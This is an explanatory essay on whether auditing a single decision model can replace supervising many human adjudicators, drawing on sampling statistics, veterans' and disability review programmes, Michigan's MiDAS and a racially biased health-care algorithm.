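# Does auditing one deployed model replace supervising thousands of human decision-makers?

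## What do auditing a model and supervising people each involve?

Governments, banks and insurers decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, whether a borrower gets a loan, or whether a policy pays for a treatment. For most of the last century, people made these decisions one at a time, and other people checked some of their work. Computer models now make or shape a growing number of them. This changes the checking as much as the deciding, because a model that replaces a thousand employees also replaces a thousand separate sources of mistakes with one.

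Unemployment insurance in the United States is a typical example. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how states decide claims. A person files a claim explaining how they lost their job, the state notifies the former employer, who may dispute the account, and an adjudicator decides whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and left work through no fault of their own. Checking earnings is mostly arithmetic, but deciding fault can depend on whose account the adjudicator believes. Understaffed state agencies have begun to give parts of this work to AI, and one credits its system with clearing a massive backlog in a month. New Zealand's benefits service, Work and Income, is more cautious. Its *Modernising our processes* sets out plans to automate more decisions from July 2026, but only those that follow clear criteria and need no discretion,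 and without generative AI.

Suppose an agency employs 1,000 adjudicators who each make 1,000 decisions a year, a million in all, and plans to replace them with one AI model. (All figures about this agency are illustrative.) Could auditing the model replace supervising the adjudicators?

People who think auditing a model can replace supervising human decision-makers argue that one evaluation covers every decision the model makes, so checking each decision takes far less work. Critics argue that the model will repeat any fault the evaluation misses in every decision it can affect.

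### Three jobs inside supervision

Supervision means continually measuring and correcting the people who make decisions, and holding them to account. These are separate jobs, but they are easy to mistake for one because a good manager may do all three in an afternoon.

Measuring means finding out how good the decisions are as a whole, usually by the error rate, which is the share of decisions that are wrong by a stated standard. Correcting means finding the claimants who got the wrong answer and giving them the right one. Holding to account means that an identifiable person answers for the results to a superior, a court or the public, and has something to lose if the results are bad.

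An agency can do one of these well and another hardly at all. Suppose the invented agency knows that 5% of its decisions, or 50,000 a year, are wrong. It still does not know which ones. If it reviews 1,000 files, it will find about 50 of the mistakes, but the review will not help the other 49,950 or so claimants.

Something similar happened at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears cases from veterans who dispute decisions on their benefits. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, Board staff review a random sample of draft decisions each month for certain types of error, and the Board tracks what happens to decisions that veterans appeal to a court. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examines how this review worked over nearly 15 years and almost 600,000 cases. A team of staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10% of drafts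 and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error, so that the judge could fix it before the decision went out. The review was therefore supposed to both measure quality and correct errors. It had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and internal records suggested that this was because meeting the target for "accuracy" conflicted with correcting errors.

Because the drafts were selected for review at random, this result is hard to attribute to differences between the reviewed drafts and the rest. This is only one board with one target, and other agencies may do better. But confusion about the purpose of such reviews extends beyond the Board. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, which draws on interviews with senior officials and internal papers from three federal agencies, reports that it was deeply unclear what the agencies wanted quality assurance to do. A good accuracy figure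 is therefore weak evidence that anyone is correcting the errors.

Official rules for AI in government treat checking a system and giving people recourse as separate duties. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, issued a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, a category that it presumes to include systems whose output is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims. Agencies must test such a system before they use it and monitor it afterwards. Under a separate heading, they must give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. A named individual must also sign to accept the risk. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* likewise lists ensuring quality and providing recourse as different duties.

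### What an audit does

An audit is a structured examination of a model or an organisation against stated criteria, by someone other than the people who built or run it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives a similar definition that emphasises systematic, independent and evidence-based work. An audit of a model usually centres on an evaluation, in which the auditors run the model on a set of cases and infer from the results how it will behave in use.

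Auditing a model is mostly measuring. The auditors estimate its error rate and, if they are thorough, describe where the errors fall. The agency may use their findings to repair the model, reopen old claims, or ask an official to explain why nobody noticed the errors earlier. But the auditors do not reopen claims themselves, and a wrongly refused claimant cannot hold them responsible for the decision. The claimant cannot hold the model responsible either, because it cannot be dismissed.

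Strong supporters of auditing accept this limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for far more outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, but it describes auditing as a complement to internal safety practices and regulation, not a replacement for them. It also borrows the financial auditing term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower task that auditors take on. Auditing may therefore replace supervision for measuring but not for correction or accountability, so people can't settle whether audits replace supervision until they say which of these jobs they mean.

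### How a sample measures an error rate

An agency that decides a million claims a year estimates how many it got wrong by reviewing a random sample rather than deciding every claim again. Every decision has the same chance of selection. Reviewers carefully decide each sampled claim again and count the disagreements. If 100 of 1,000 sampled files are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate for the whole year is 10%.

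Another draw of 1,000 files would have given a slightly different count, perhaps 93 or 108. Statisticians express this luck of the draw as a margin of error. For a large body of decisions the usual formula is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the error rate and n is the number of files in the sample. The 1.96 sets the margin wide enough to take in the true rate in about 95 draws out of 100. For an error rate of 10% it works out like this:

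| Files in the sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 percentage points either way |
| 1,000 | 1.9 percentage points either way |
| 10,000 | 0.6 percentage points either way |

Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many files.

The formula does not include the total number of decisions. Strictly, it needs a small adjustment for that total, but the adjustment matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of it. With a sample of 1,000 files, the margin is 1.8 points if the agency made 10,000 decisions, and 1.9 points if it made a million or a hundred million.

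All of this applies equally to people and models. A random sample of 1,000 files gives the invented agency's overall error rate to within about two percentage points, both before and after the model is introduced. But if a manager wants to know about individual decision-makers, 1,000 files spread over 1,000 adjudicators is only one file each, which reveals almost nothing about any of them. Even reviewing 100 files each, or 100,000 in total, would leave every adjudicator's error rate uncertain by more than five percentage points. The model is a single decision-maker, so all 1,000 files provide evidence about it, which is why there is hope that checking it could be much cheaper.

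A sample can also miss errors. Reviewers judge each decision against the standard they apply, so they won't count a mistake in the standard itself. A sample is also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault in the model causes one wrong decision in 10,000, the agency will wrong 100 people a year, and a sample of 1,000 files has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

### Bias, noise and correlated errors

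Two offices with the same error rate can differ in noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, across people or occasions. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs acknowledged that in many cases adjudicators of equal competence could review the same evidence and reach different decisions. A veteran's result therefore depended partly on who reviewed the file. The department did not systematically assess how much adjudicators' decisions differed. A model can also be noisy, if it gives different answers when an operator runs the same claim twice.

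Bias is error that leans in one direction. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes an algorithm that American health systems used to identify the sickest patients for extra help. Its designers measured sickness by health-care spending because those figures were easy to get. Society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm understated Black patients' needs in every health system that relied on it. Removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who received the extra help. People can share a bias too. In an earlier experiment, Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés and found that a white-sounding name raised interview callbacks by 50%.

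Errors can be independent or correlated. They are independent when the chance that one decision is wrong doesn't depend on whether another is, as when an adjudicator mistypes a wage and only that claimant suffers. They are correlated when they tend to occur together because they share a cause. A workforce can make correlated errors. For example, if the agency sends out a training note with last year's earnings threshold in it, every adjudicator who trusts the note will refuse the same sort of claimant. With a single model, the shared cause is always present because the same model makes every decision. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers a similar problem under "aggregate risk", which includes the reliance of several models on common assumptions, data or methodologies.

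Reviewers cannot tell the two patterns apart from the error rate alone. The agency's 50,000 wrong decisions a year could be slips scattered across claimants of every kind, or they could all involve seasonal workers whose irregular pay the model processes incorrectly in the same way each time. A sample of 1,000 files would contain about 50 errors in either case, so reviewers would have to check what the wrong files have in common. The remedies also differ, because a second adjudicator will often catch a colleague's slip, but running the same model again will usually reproduce its error. New Zealand's plan accounts for this by requiring a person, never the automated process, to review any automated decision that a claimant disputes.

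Michigan's automated review of unemployment cases is a real example of correlated error on a large scale. The state introduced the system, called MiDAS, in 2013. Within two years, the state had charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation and demanded roughly five times what it had paid them, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). *Evaluation as Due Process* reports a 93% error rate in a review of about 22,000 of the fraud accusations.

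### The model and the deployed system

It also matters whether auditors test the model or the whole deployed system. A model turns inputs into outputs, and OMB defines an AI model as one component of an information system. Claimants deal with the deployed system, which includes the model and the instructions, data, tools and software around it. Michigan's AI case reader for food assistance, for example, uses Google's Vertex AI, a general platform for building and running AI applications. Testing a model on that platform would not be the same as testing what happens to a Michigan family's application.

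At the invented agency, ordinary mistakes could cause this gap. The written instructions to the model might contain an old income limit, or the software that scans payslips might read a 1 as a 7. The model would handle every input correctly, pass its audit, and still refuse people who qualify. Concluding from that audit that the whole system works would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means judging the whole from a part examined in isolation. The Federal Reserve similarly warns banks that even a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk when people misapply it, although its guidance does not cover generative AI. Testing the model alone gives auditors only the model's error rate, so to learn the agency's they need to sample claims that the whole system decided.

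## What does supervising thousands of people cost, and how well does it work?

Auditing a model saves money only if it costs less than an agency now spends on checking its staff, and it lowers the quality of oversight only if that checking works. In the agencies with the best records, reviewers check a few percent of decisions, and it's often unclear whether this improves the decisions they don't check.

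### What agencies check, and what it costs

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides about 100,000 cases a year. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board's reviewers read about 300 draft decisions a month, or roughly 3.6% of the total. The Board used the standard margin-of-error formula to choose a sample that would measure monthly accuracy to within five percentage points, both for cases under the old appeals law and for cases under the new one. The sample is large enough for that purpose, but reviewers who read 3.6% of drafts will miss about 96% of the mistakes, however careful they are.

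Social Security's disability hearings provide actual prices. About 1,500 administrative law judges hear appeals from people whom the agency has refused disability benefits, and several offices review samples of their work. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) lists what these reviews cost and how many cases they covered. Dividing one by the other gives a cost per case:

| Review | Spending | Cases | Cost per case |
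|---|---|---|---|
| Regional offices' checks of case files and draft decisions (2016) | $5.9 million | 12,561 | about $470 |
| Division of Quality's reviews of decisions (2016) | $5.8 million | 7,690 | about $750 |
| National sample of allowances and denials (2015) | $1.7 million | 600 | about $2,800 |

Most of the spending figures are officials' estimates. Reviewers again covered a small share of cases. In 2016 they read about 20,000, equal to about 3% of the roughly 670,000 cases the judges closed in 2015.

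These prices give a rough idea of what the invented agency would pay, although unemployment claims are simpler than disability hearings and should cost less to review. At $470 to $750 a file, the illustrative costs are:

| Purpose | Files reviewed | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the error rate of the whole workforce | 1,000 | $0.5 to $0.75 million |
| Estimate each adjudicator's error rate, roughly | 100,000 | $47 to $75 million |
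| Find every wrong decision | 1,000,000 | $470 to $750 million |

Measuring a workforce as a whole is already cheap, but assessing each person and finding each mistake is expensive, so agencies mostly don't attempt it.

Agencies also cut reviews when they fall behind. Social Security twice suspended its regional reviews in late 2016 because it needed the staff to finish pending decisions, and it did not run its national sample review in 2016 or 2017. It later dropped that review as a duplicate. As of January 2026, it still published no measure of how accurate or consistent its judges' decisions were, according to GAO.

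### The Board of Veterans' Appeals experiment

It is hard to tell whether reviewing decisions improves them, because reviewers may concentrate on difficult cases or weak staff. The decisions they review may then turn out worse than the rest even when the review helps. The Board chose drafts at random to measure accuracy, which happened to avoid this problem.

At the time of the study, about 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year. Staff attorneys checked 5 to 10% of the drafts and told the judges about legal errors before the decisions went out. A veteran could then appeal the decision to a court, which might reverse it or, much more often, send it back to the Board to decide again (a remand). If the review worked, the reviewed decisions should have been appealed and remanded less often than the others.

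In the study by Ho and colleagues, reviewed cases fared no better on appeal than unreviewed ones. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account from the Stanford institute where Ho works, describes the two groups' appeal and remand rates as indistinguishable. A small study can miss a real benefit, but roughly 30,000 to 60,000 of the cases in this one must have gone through review, which was enough to give precise estimates.

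Part of the explanation is that the Board's reviewers objected to few drafts. For over a decade the Board reported an accuracy rate of between 91 and 95%, which means its reviewers objected to between 5 and 9 drafts in every 100. Even if the judges had fixed all of those, the review would have left more than 90 in 100 unchanged. Not all of the unchanged drafts were sound. When a veteran appealed a decision that reviewers had passed as free of error, the court still remanded it nearly three-quarters of the time.

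### Why 94% accuracy was misleading

The Board kept quoting a 94% accuracy rate after the study came out. Veterans appeal only a minority of its decisions, presumably the more doubtful ones, so the remand figures do not show that three-quarters of all its decisions were wrong. In its reply to GAO, the Board pointed out that over 92% of its decisions are never appealed to the court. It added that the court reverses only one or two dozen a year, and that most remands come from an agreement between the two sides rather than a judge's ruling.

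These points have some merit, but a pass from the reviewers was still little guide to what the court would do. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed, the court remanded a very high share of them. If veterans appeal 8% of decisions and the court remands 80% of those, about 6% of all decisions come back. That happens to match the 6% error rate implied by 94% accuracy, but the decisions the court sent back are not the same 6% that the reviewers marked as wrong.

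The reviewers and the court looked for different things. Reviewers count only errors that the Board calls "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' independence, and they report one only if the team's chief and most of its members agree. The court's most common complaint is that the Board has not adequately explained its findings. Whether an explanation is adequate is usually debatable, so a reviewer following the Board's standard will tend not to count a weak explanation as an error.

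In 2002 GAO encouraged the Board to stop counting errors, such as bad formatting, that would never cause a reversal or remand, because counting them made the accuracy rate too low. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) records that the Board did so. The change made sense if the rate was meant to predict what the court would do, but the new rate predicted this badly.

The Board also had reasons to prefer a high figure, since it graded its own work and its performance measures affected its funding. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers. One of the researchers, David Ames, was not a neutral observer, because he had run the review office and designed a pilot of an alternative. But the main result doesn't depend on his judgment, since it comes from comparing randomly chosen groups. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA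 misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, argue that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve and Congress no meaningful measure of performance.

### What has changed since

GAO examined the programme again in 2023 and found basic weaknesses in how the Board handled its figures. One official calculated the accuracy rates, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO reviewed. It also didn't track whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers reported.

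The sample still gave a usable estimate of the errors the Board counts. In fiscal year 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the new appeals law, or 8.1%. GAO estimated from this that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 such decisions contained an error, although judges may have fixed some of them before the decisions were issued.

The Board has since fixed much of its record-keeping. Under a procedure adopted in December 2024, a second official certifies the calculation, and judges must say within ten days whether they will correct a reported error. According to GAO, Board officials say most judges agree to make the correction. The Board also changed the name of its "accuracy rate" to the more modest "quality assurance rate". But as of March 2025 it had not finished a plan for studying why the common errors happen, and it rejects GAO's recommendation to study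 how consistent its judges are.

The Board's staff are under more pressure to work quickly. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that the department raised the quotas for the Board's roughly 1,000 attorneys. In a survey their union commissioned, about 97% said the new quotas made errors more likely. The union is in a legal dispute with the department, so the survey is not impartial evidence. The department says its internal measures show accuracy rising.

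The Veterans Benefits Administration, which makes the initial decisions on veterans' claims, has had similar trouble with its own checks. *The Systematic Technical Accuracy Review Program Has Not Adequately Identified and Corrected* (2020), a report by the VA's inspector general, describes a national programme with 12 analysts and six senior reviewers. Separate teams check individual employees' work. The inspector general's staff examined 100 claims and estimated that about 55% had deficiencies, including procedural ones such as an unnecessary medical examination. With so few claims, that estimate could be off by roughly ten percentage points either way.

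The agency also failed to ensure that staff made corrections accurately or on time for about 82% of the claims that needed them. Senior reviewers looked only at claims in which an analyst had already found an error, so nobody could catch an error in a claim the analyst had passed. Regional offices said the feedback was too old to use.

Estimates of the agency's accuracy still depend on who reviews the claims. The agency reports that about 83% of claims were free of error in 2026, up from about 79% in 2024. The inspector general's office told NOTUS that it finds a higher error rate because the agency's reviewers use a limited checklist, while the office's auditors look for any departure from policy or law. Some errors are concentrated in one kind of claim. Barrett (2026), in *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment*, reports at least one error in each of 17,900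 disability cases over a single year. So many errors on one narrow subject may mean that staff shared a misunderstanding rather than making independent mistakes.

### How much people disagree

None of these programmes measures noise. A reviewer normally sees one decision per case and asks whether it is defensible. If two adjudicators would decide the same claim in opposite ways, a lenient reviewer might pass either decision.

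A noise audit measures the disagreement directly. A group of professionals each judge the same realistic cases alone, and the organisers compare their answers. When the answers are prices, the organisers can express the gap between each pair of figures as a percentage of the pair's average. For example, if one underwriter (the person who sets an insurance premium) asks $10,000 for a policy and another asks $17,600, the gap is 55%.

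The organisers of a noise audit don't need to know the right price, because two different prices for the same policy can't both be right. But because the audit only compares prices with each other, it can't find bias. If every underwriter charged 30% too much for every policy, the audit would find no noise.

The best-known example comes from the book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) summarises its results. Two of the three ran a noise audit at an insurance company and found a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy, and 43% between claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. They also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they would expect between experts, and the median answer was 10%. This is only one insurer, but if managers elsewhere underestimate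 variation as much as this comparison suggests, many of them don't know how inconsistent the decisions they supervise are.

The book divides noise into three types. Level noise means some people are harsher or more generous than others overall. Pattern noise means people react differently to particular cases, so an adjudicator who is generally lenient may be strict about seasonal workers. Occasion noise means the same person decides the same case differently at different times. To detect occasion noise, an organisation has to give people the same case twice without their recognising it.

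In a noise audit at the invented agency, 50 adjudicators could each decide the same 20 claims. Those 1,000 decisions would take about as much work as one adjudicator does in a year, far less than reviewing every adjudicator's files.

Social Security's hearings show how much noise can matter to claimants. The agency generally assigns cases to judges at random within each area, so judges in the same area should see similar claimants over many cases. GAO analysed about 3.3 million decisions from 2007 to 2015 and adjusted for differences between claimants, judges and hearing offices. It estimated that a typical claimant would have a 42% chance of receiving benefits from a judge near the strict end of the range, and an 88% chance from one near the generous end. The gap between judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 20 percentage points.

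This is not quite a noise audit, because no two judges decided the same case. GAO also had no measure of how severe each claimant's disability was. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between their cases explain a 46-point difference between judges, but GAO's analysis cannot show whether the strict or the generous judges were closer to the law.

### What human supervision does well

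The Board experiment is strong evidence against one form of supervision, in which a reviewer sends a judge a memo about one draft. It provides much less evidence about training, mentoring and advice from colleagues, which are meant to improve all of a person's later decisions.

Since 2006, Social Security has put its new judges through a three-phase training programme that includes nine months of regular sessions with an experienced judge. Judges can use an online tool to see why the agency's Appeals Council sent their decisions back and to get training on the problem. The agency has also made "heat maps" of errors, which managers can use to see whether many judges are making a mistake or one judge keeps repeating it.

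Between 2007 and 2015, the gap between strict and generous judges on a typical claim narrowed from 50 points to 45. Officials credited closer quality review and better training, among other things. They may be right, but GAO could not establish that the change was statistically significant, and the agency had not formally evaluated the online tool.

Firm rules seem able to do more. After a 1984 law led to mandatory sentencing ranges for US federal judges, variation between sentences fell significantly, according to strategy+business. When the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005, the disparity doubled.

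People also correct one another outside formal programmes. Some of the Board's attorneys and judges told GAO that an unofficial staff blog about court decisions was more useful than the official notices because it was quicker and more detailed. A few praised a judge who summarised new rulings in a daily email.

Managers who are close to the work can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. At Social Security, officials learned that one judge was giving poor instructions to the staff who draft decisions. They then realised that the agency had never issued formal guidance on how to write these instructions, and in 2013 they wrote some for all the judges. A sample of finished decisions might have shown that some were badly drafted, but not that the instructions were to blame.

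Staff can also report problems at their own agency. In 2017, about 100 of the Board's attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in its management, citing higher quotas and inadequate training. The Board was reporting high accuracy at the time, and these concerns did not show up in its accuracy figures. An agency that replaces such staff with a model loses this source of warnings.

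Still, managers don't always use their closeness to the work to improve quality. Between 2007 and 2016, Social Security issued about 1,330 written directives to individual judges about their performance. About 95% concerned timeliness and only about 2% compliance with policy.

Agencies don't necessarily check decisions more carefully after automating them. In 2026 VA OIG found that VA's quality review was less rigorous for automated claims than for traditional ones.

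The cost of checking people may also fall. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that agencies with only enough staff to review a small sample could use AI tools to evaluate every decision continuously. In 2017, Social Security was already testing software that flags possible errors in the text of disability decisions. A fair comparison would therefore weigh auditing a model against supervising people with the help of these tools.

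## Why might one model be easier to check than a workforce?

An auditor can run experiments on a model that nobody could run on a workforce. The auditor can put a claim through the model, change one detail and run it again, thousands of times if necessary. A human adjudicator would get tired, recognise the claim or guess the purpose of the test.

*Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a post from the Princeton technology policy centre CITP, makes an early version of this argument. If you ask a person whether they treated some group fairly, they may lie or sincerely give a false answer. With an algorithm, you can check whether it received information about group membership, or change that information and see whether the result changes. *The one great thing about unfair algorithms* (2016), a post on mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog mathbabe, argues that the unfairness of algorithms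 is at least measurable, though algorithms are not inherently fair.

### Two studies of racial bias

Mullainathan makes the case by comparing the résumé experiment and the health-care study, both of which he co-wrote.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent each employer four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other had a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. The researchers chose first names from Massachusetts birth records and surveyed people in Chicago to check that they associated the names with the intended race. They set up voicemail lines to receive employers' calls.

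In an experiment where researchers assigned applicants' names at random, employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the assignment was random, the names must have caused the gap. A white name brought as many extra callbacks as about eight more years of experience. The experiment measured callbacks, not job offers, and tested only distinctive names, which many Black Americans don't have.

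The study also could not identify which employers discriminated. About 83% of the advertisements produced no callbacks. Employers favoured the white applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46. That imbalance is strong evidence of discrimination across the group, but an employer who called back one applicant out of four may just have liked that résumé.

In the second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained an algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for an extra-care programme. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

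At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. If the hospital had selected patients so that the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off, the Black share of automatically identified patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers could also find the cause, because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later records. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergencies and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it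 predicted flare-ups of chronic illness.

Mullainathan compares auditing the algorithm to asking it hundreds of thousands of times what it would do with a patient. The résumé study, by contrast, took months of covert preparation before it produced any data.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between people and algorithms. The researchers in the résumé study were outsiders writing to strangers, while those in the health study had inside information, which Obermeyer and colleagues call a rare opportunity because companies usually keep such algorithms private. An organisation testing its own staff could do much better than the résumé researchers. The invented agency, for example, could slip test claims into its adjudicators' queues.

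But human adjudicators could not be tested on the same scale. An adjudicator who saw the same claim twice with different names might well notice, and 100 test claims would take up a tenth of that person's year. The results would also describe only that adjudicator. The model could decide 100,000 test claims without delaying anyone's benefit.

### Tracing a gap to its cause

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) bases a legal argument on this comparison. American law forbids discrimination, but a gap between groups does not prove it. Courts struggle to find out why a person made a decision, because people conceal their reasons and often don't know them.

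An algorithm that screens job applicants leaves more to examine than a manager does. Its builders have to choose which past cases it learns from, which outcome it predicts and what information it may use. A training procedure then turns those choices into a "screener", the formula that scores each new applicant. A manager can say they want good workers without deciding what that means, but someone building an algorithm to hire police officers has to pick an outcome. If they pick arrests, the algorithm will favour people who are likely to make many arrests over people who would get on well with the community.

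If the screener gives one group lower scores, investigators can check in turn whether the builders picked a bad outcome to predict, used unrepresentative past cases or left out useful information. The groups may instead differ because of something outside the decision, such as worse schools. Investigators can also change one of the builders' choices and see what would have happened, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with their three targets. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a similar exercise on pre-trial release in New York, which found that an algorithm could in principle let the courts jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

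Kleinberg and colleagues say that it is impossible, in general, to understand an algorithm by reading its code, so investigators have to run it. The law must therefore require organisations to store every component, including the training data, and let investigators examine and experiment with them. Without these safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the necessary regulation did not exist, and called for a well-funded agency with highly trained auditors.

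A model is easier to check than a workforce if someone has kept the records and lets auditors use them. If the invented agency bought a model whose supplier kept everything secret, it might understand its own decisions less well than when it could at least question its adjudicators.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The simplest experiment on a model changes one attribute of a case and holds everything else fixed. To find out whether claimants' names affect its decisions, the invented agency could proceed as follows:

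1. Take 2,000 past claims and make two copies of each, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name.
2. Run all 4,000 copies through the model.
3. Count the pairs in which the two copies get different decisions, and note which name did better.
4. Read those claims to see what they have in common.

Suppose the decision changes in 100 of the 2,000 pairs, with the white name doing better in 70 and the Black name in 30. The net effect is 40 decisions in 2,000, or two percentage points. If names made no consistent difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. If the agency then read the 100 claims, it might find that most involve a dispute about why the person left work, and it would know where to look for the cause.

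Pairing makes the test efficient because the two copies differ only in the name. With these illustrative figures, about 1,000 pairs would give the agency an 80% chance of detecting the two-point effect. If it instead compared real claimants from two groups, and approved about half of all claims, it would need nearly 10,000 people in each group for the same chance. Giving each copy to a different adjudicator would lose some of this advantage, because the two adjudicators would disagree about some claims regardless of the names.

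But this test would have found nothing wrong with the health-care algorithm. Its developers had left race out of the inputs, so there was no race field to change. A model can still use proxies, which are other facts that correlate with the missing attribute. In a segregated city, for example, a person's neighbourhood or school can reveal a good deal about their race. If the agency changes the name on a claim but leaves the address, it measures only the effect of the name.

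The health-care algorithm's main fault was the outcome it was trained to predict, and changing a patient's details would not have exposed this. The researchers found the fault by comparing the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of health. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) generalise this approach in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*. They criticise the usual focus on whether race affects a decision, because a "race-blind" process can still treat similarly qualified people differently. They propose measuring those unjustified gaps directly in both human and machine decisions.

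At the invented agency, this would mean comparing refusal rates among claimants who really qualified. To establish who qualified, reviewers would have to decide a sample of claims carefully themselves. That takes the same expensive human judgment as ordinary quality review, whereas the name test can be run without knowing the correct decisions and costs little more than the computing.

A model can also pass every test of bias and still be useless. A model that approved claims at random would favour no name, neighbourhood or race. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes this complaint about software that screens job applicants. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance.

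### Does one correction fix every decision?

Mullainathan also argues that algorithms are easier to repair. After Obermeyer and colleagues finished their analysis, they contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the algorithm's target from future cost to a combination of cost and health, without retraining any doctors or nurses. This cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

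This test used stored data, and the researchers still hoped to bring the improvement into a future version of the product. That December, Mullainathan wrote that the researchers and the manufacturer had both built prototypes, and that many health systems had accepted the researchers' offer of free help.

Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the manufacturer, publicly called the study's conclusions misleading. Optum said the score was only one of many things that health systems should consider, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. But doctors at the hospital in the study had corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised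 the figure to 26.9%.

FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. A correction reaches every decision made with the corrected version, but other developers and their customers have to make their own corrections. A year after the study, *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020) reported that at least half a dozen other commonly used products predicted costs in a similar way. None of the developers of the most widely used systems warned customers about racial disparities.

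Among dozens of well-known harmful algorithms, Narayanan finds few for which treating the problem as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and a British police force changed a tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. In other cases, the fault lay in the institution around the algorithm, or people had no way to appeal. Even so, Narayanan agrees that bias is relatively easy to quantify in a centralised, automated system.

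Changing people is difficult too. In the résumé experiment, federal contractors and employers who advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" favoured white names as much as other employers did. Mullainathan adds that training against implicit bias appears to have a modest effect at best. But people do respond to some measures, as federal judges did to mandatory sentencing ranges.

If the invented agency found that its model mishandled seasonal workers' pay, it could install a corrected version over a weekend and test it on the same claims. If its adjudicators made the same mistake, the agency would have to send a correction to all 1,000 of them, and some would misread or forget it. The model would be easier to correct, but in both cases the agency would still have to find and compensate the people it had wrongly refused.

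### From scoring formulas to language models

The health-care algorithm was a scoring formula with a single stated target, but a language model, which reads and writes ordinary text, is harder to examine in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the training procedure, the screener and the training data are fixed and stored for inspection. An agency that rents a language model usually has no access to the data used to train it. The supplier also did not train the model to predict one outcome, such as who qualifies for unemployment benefit. The agency states that goal in written instructions, which the model may follow imperfectly.

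Investigators can therefore trace much less of a language model's behaviour to particular choices by its builders. They can still experiment on it, but the experiments need more care.

A model is harder to check if it chooses its words partly at random, as many language models do, because the same claim can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose the model approves a borderline claim 60% of the time with one name and 50% with another. If the auditors run each version once, the decisions will differ about half the time, but they would also do so if the name had no effect and the model approved both versions 55% of the time. One changed decision is therefore almost no evidence that the name matters. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference would still be about 14 percentage points, and with 1,000 runs it would be about four. Averaging over many different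 claims also works, as in the test with 2,000 pairs, but it won't show which individual claimants the name affected.

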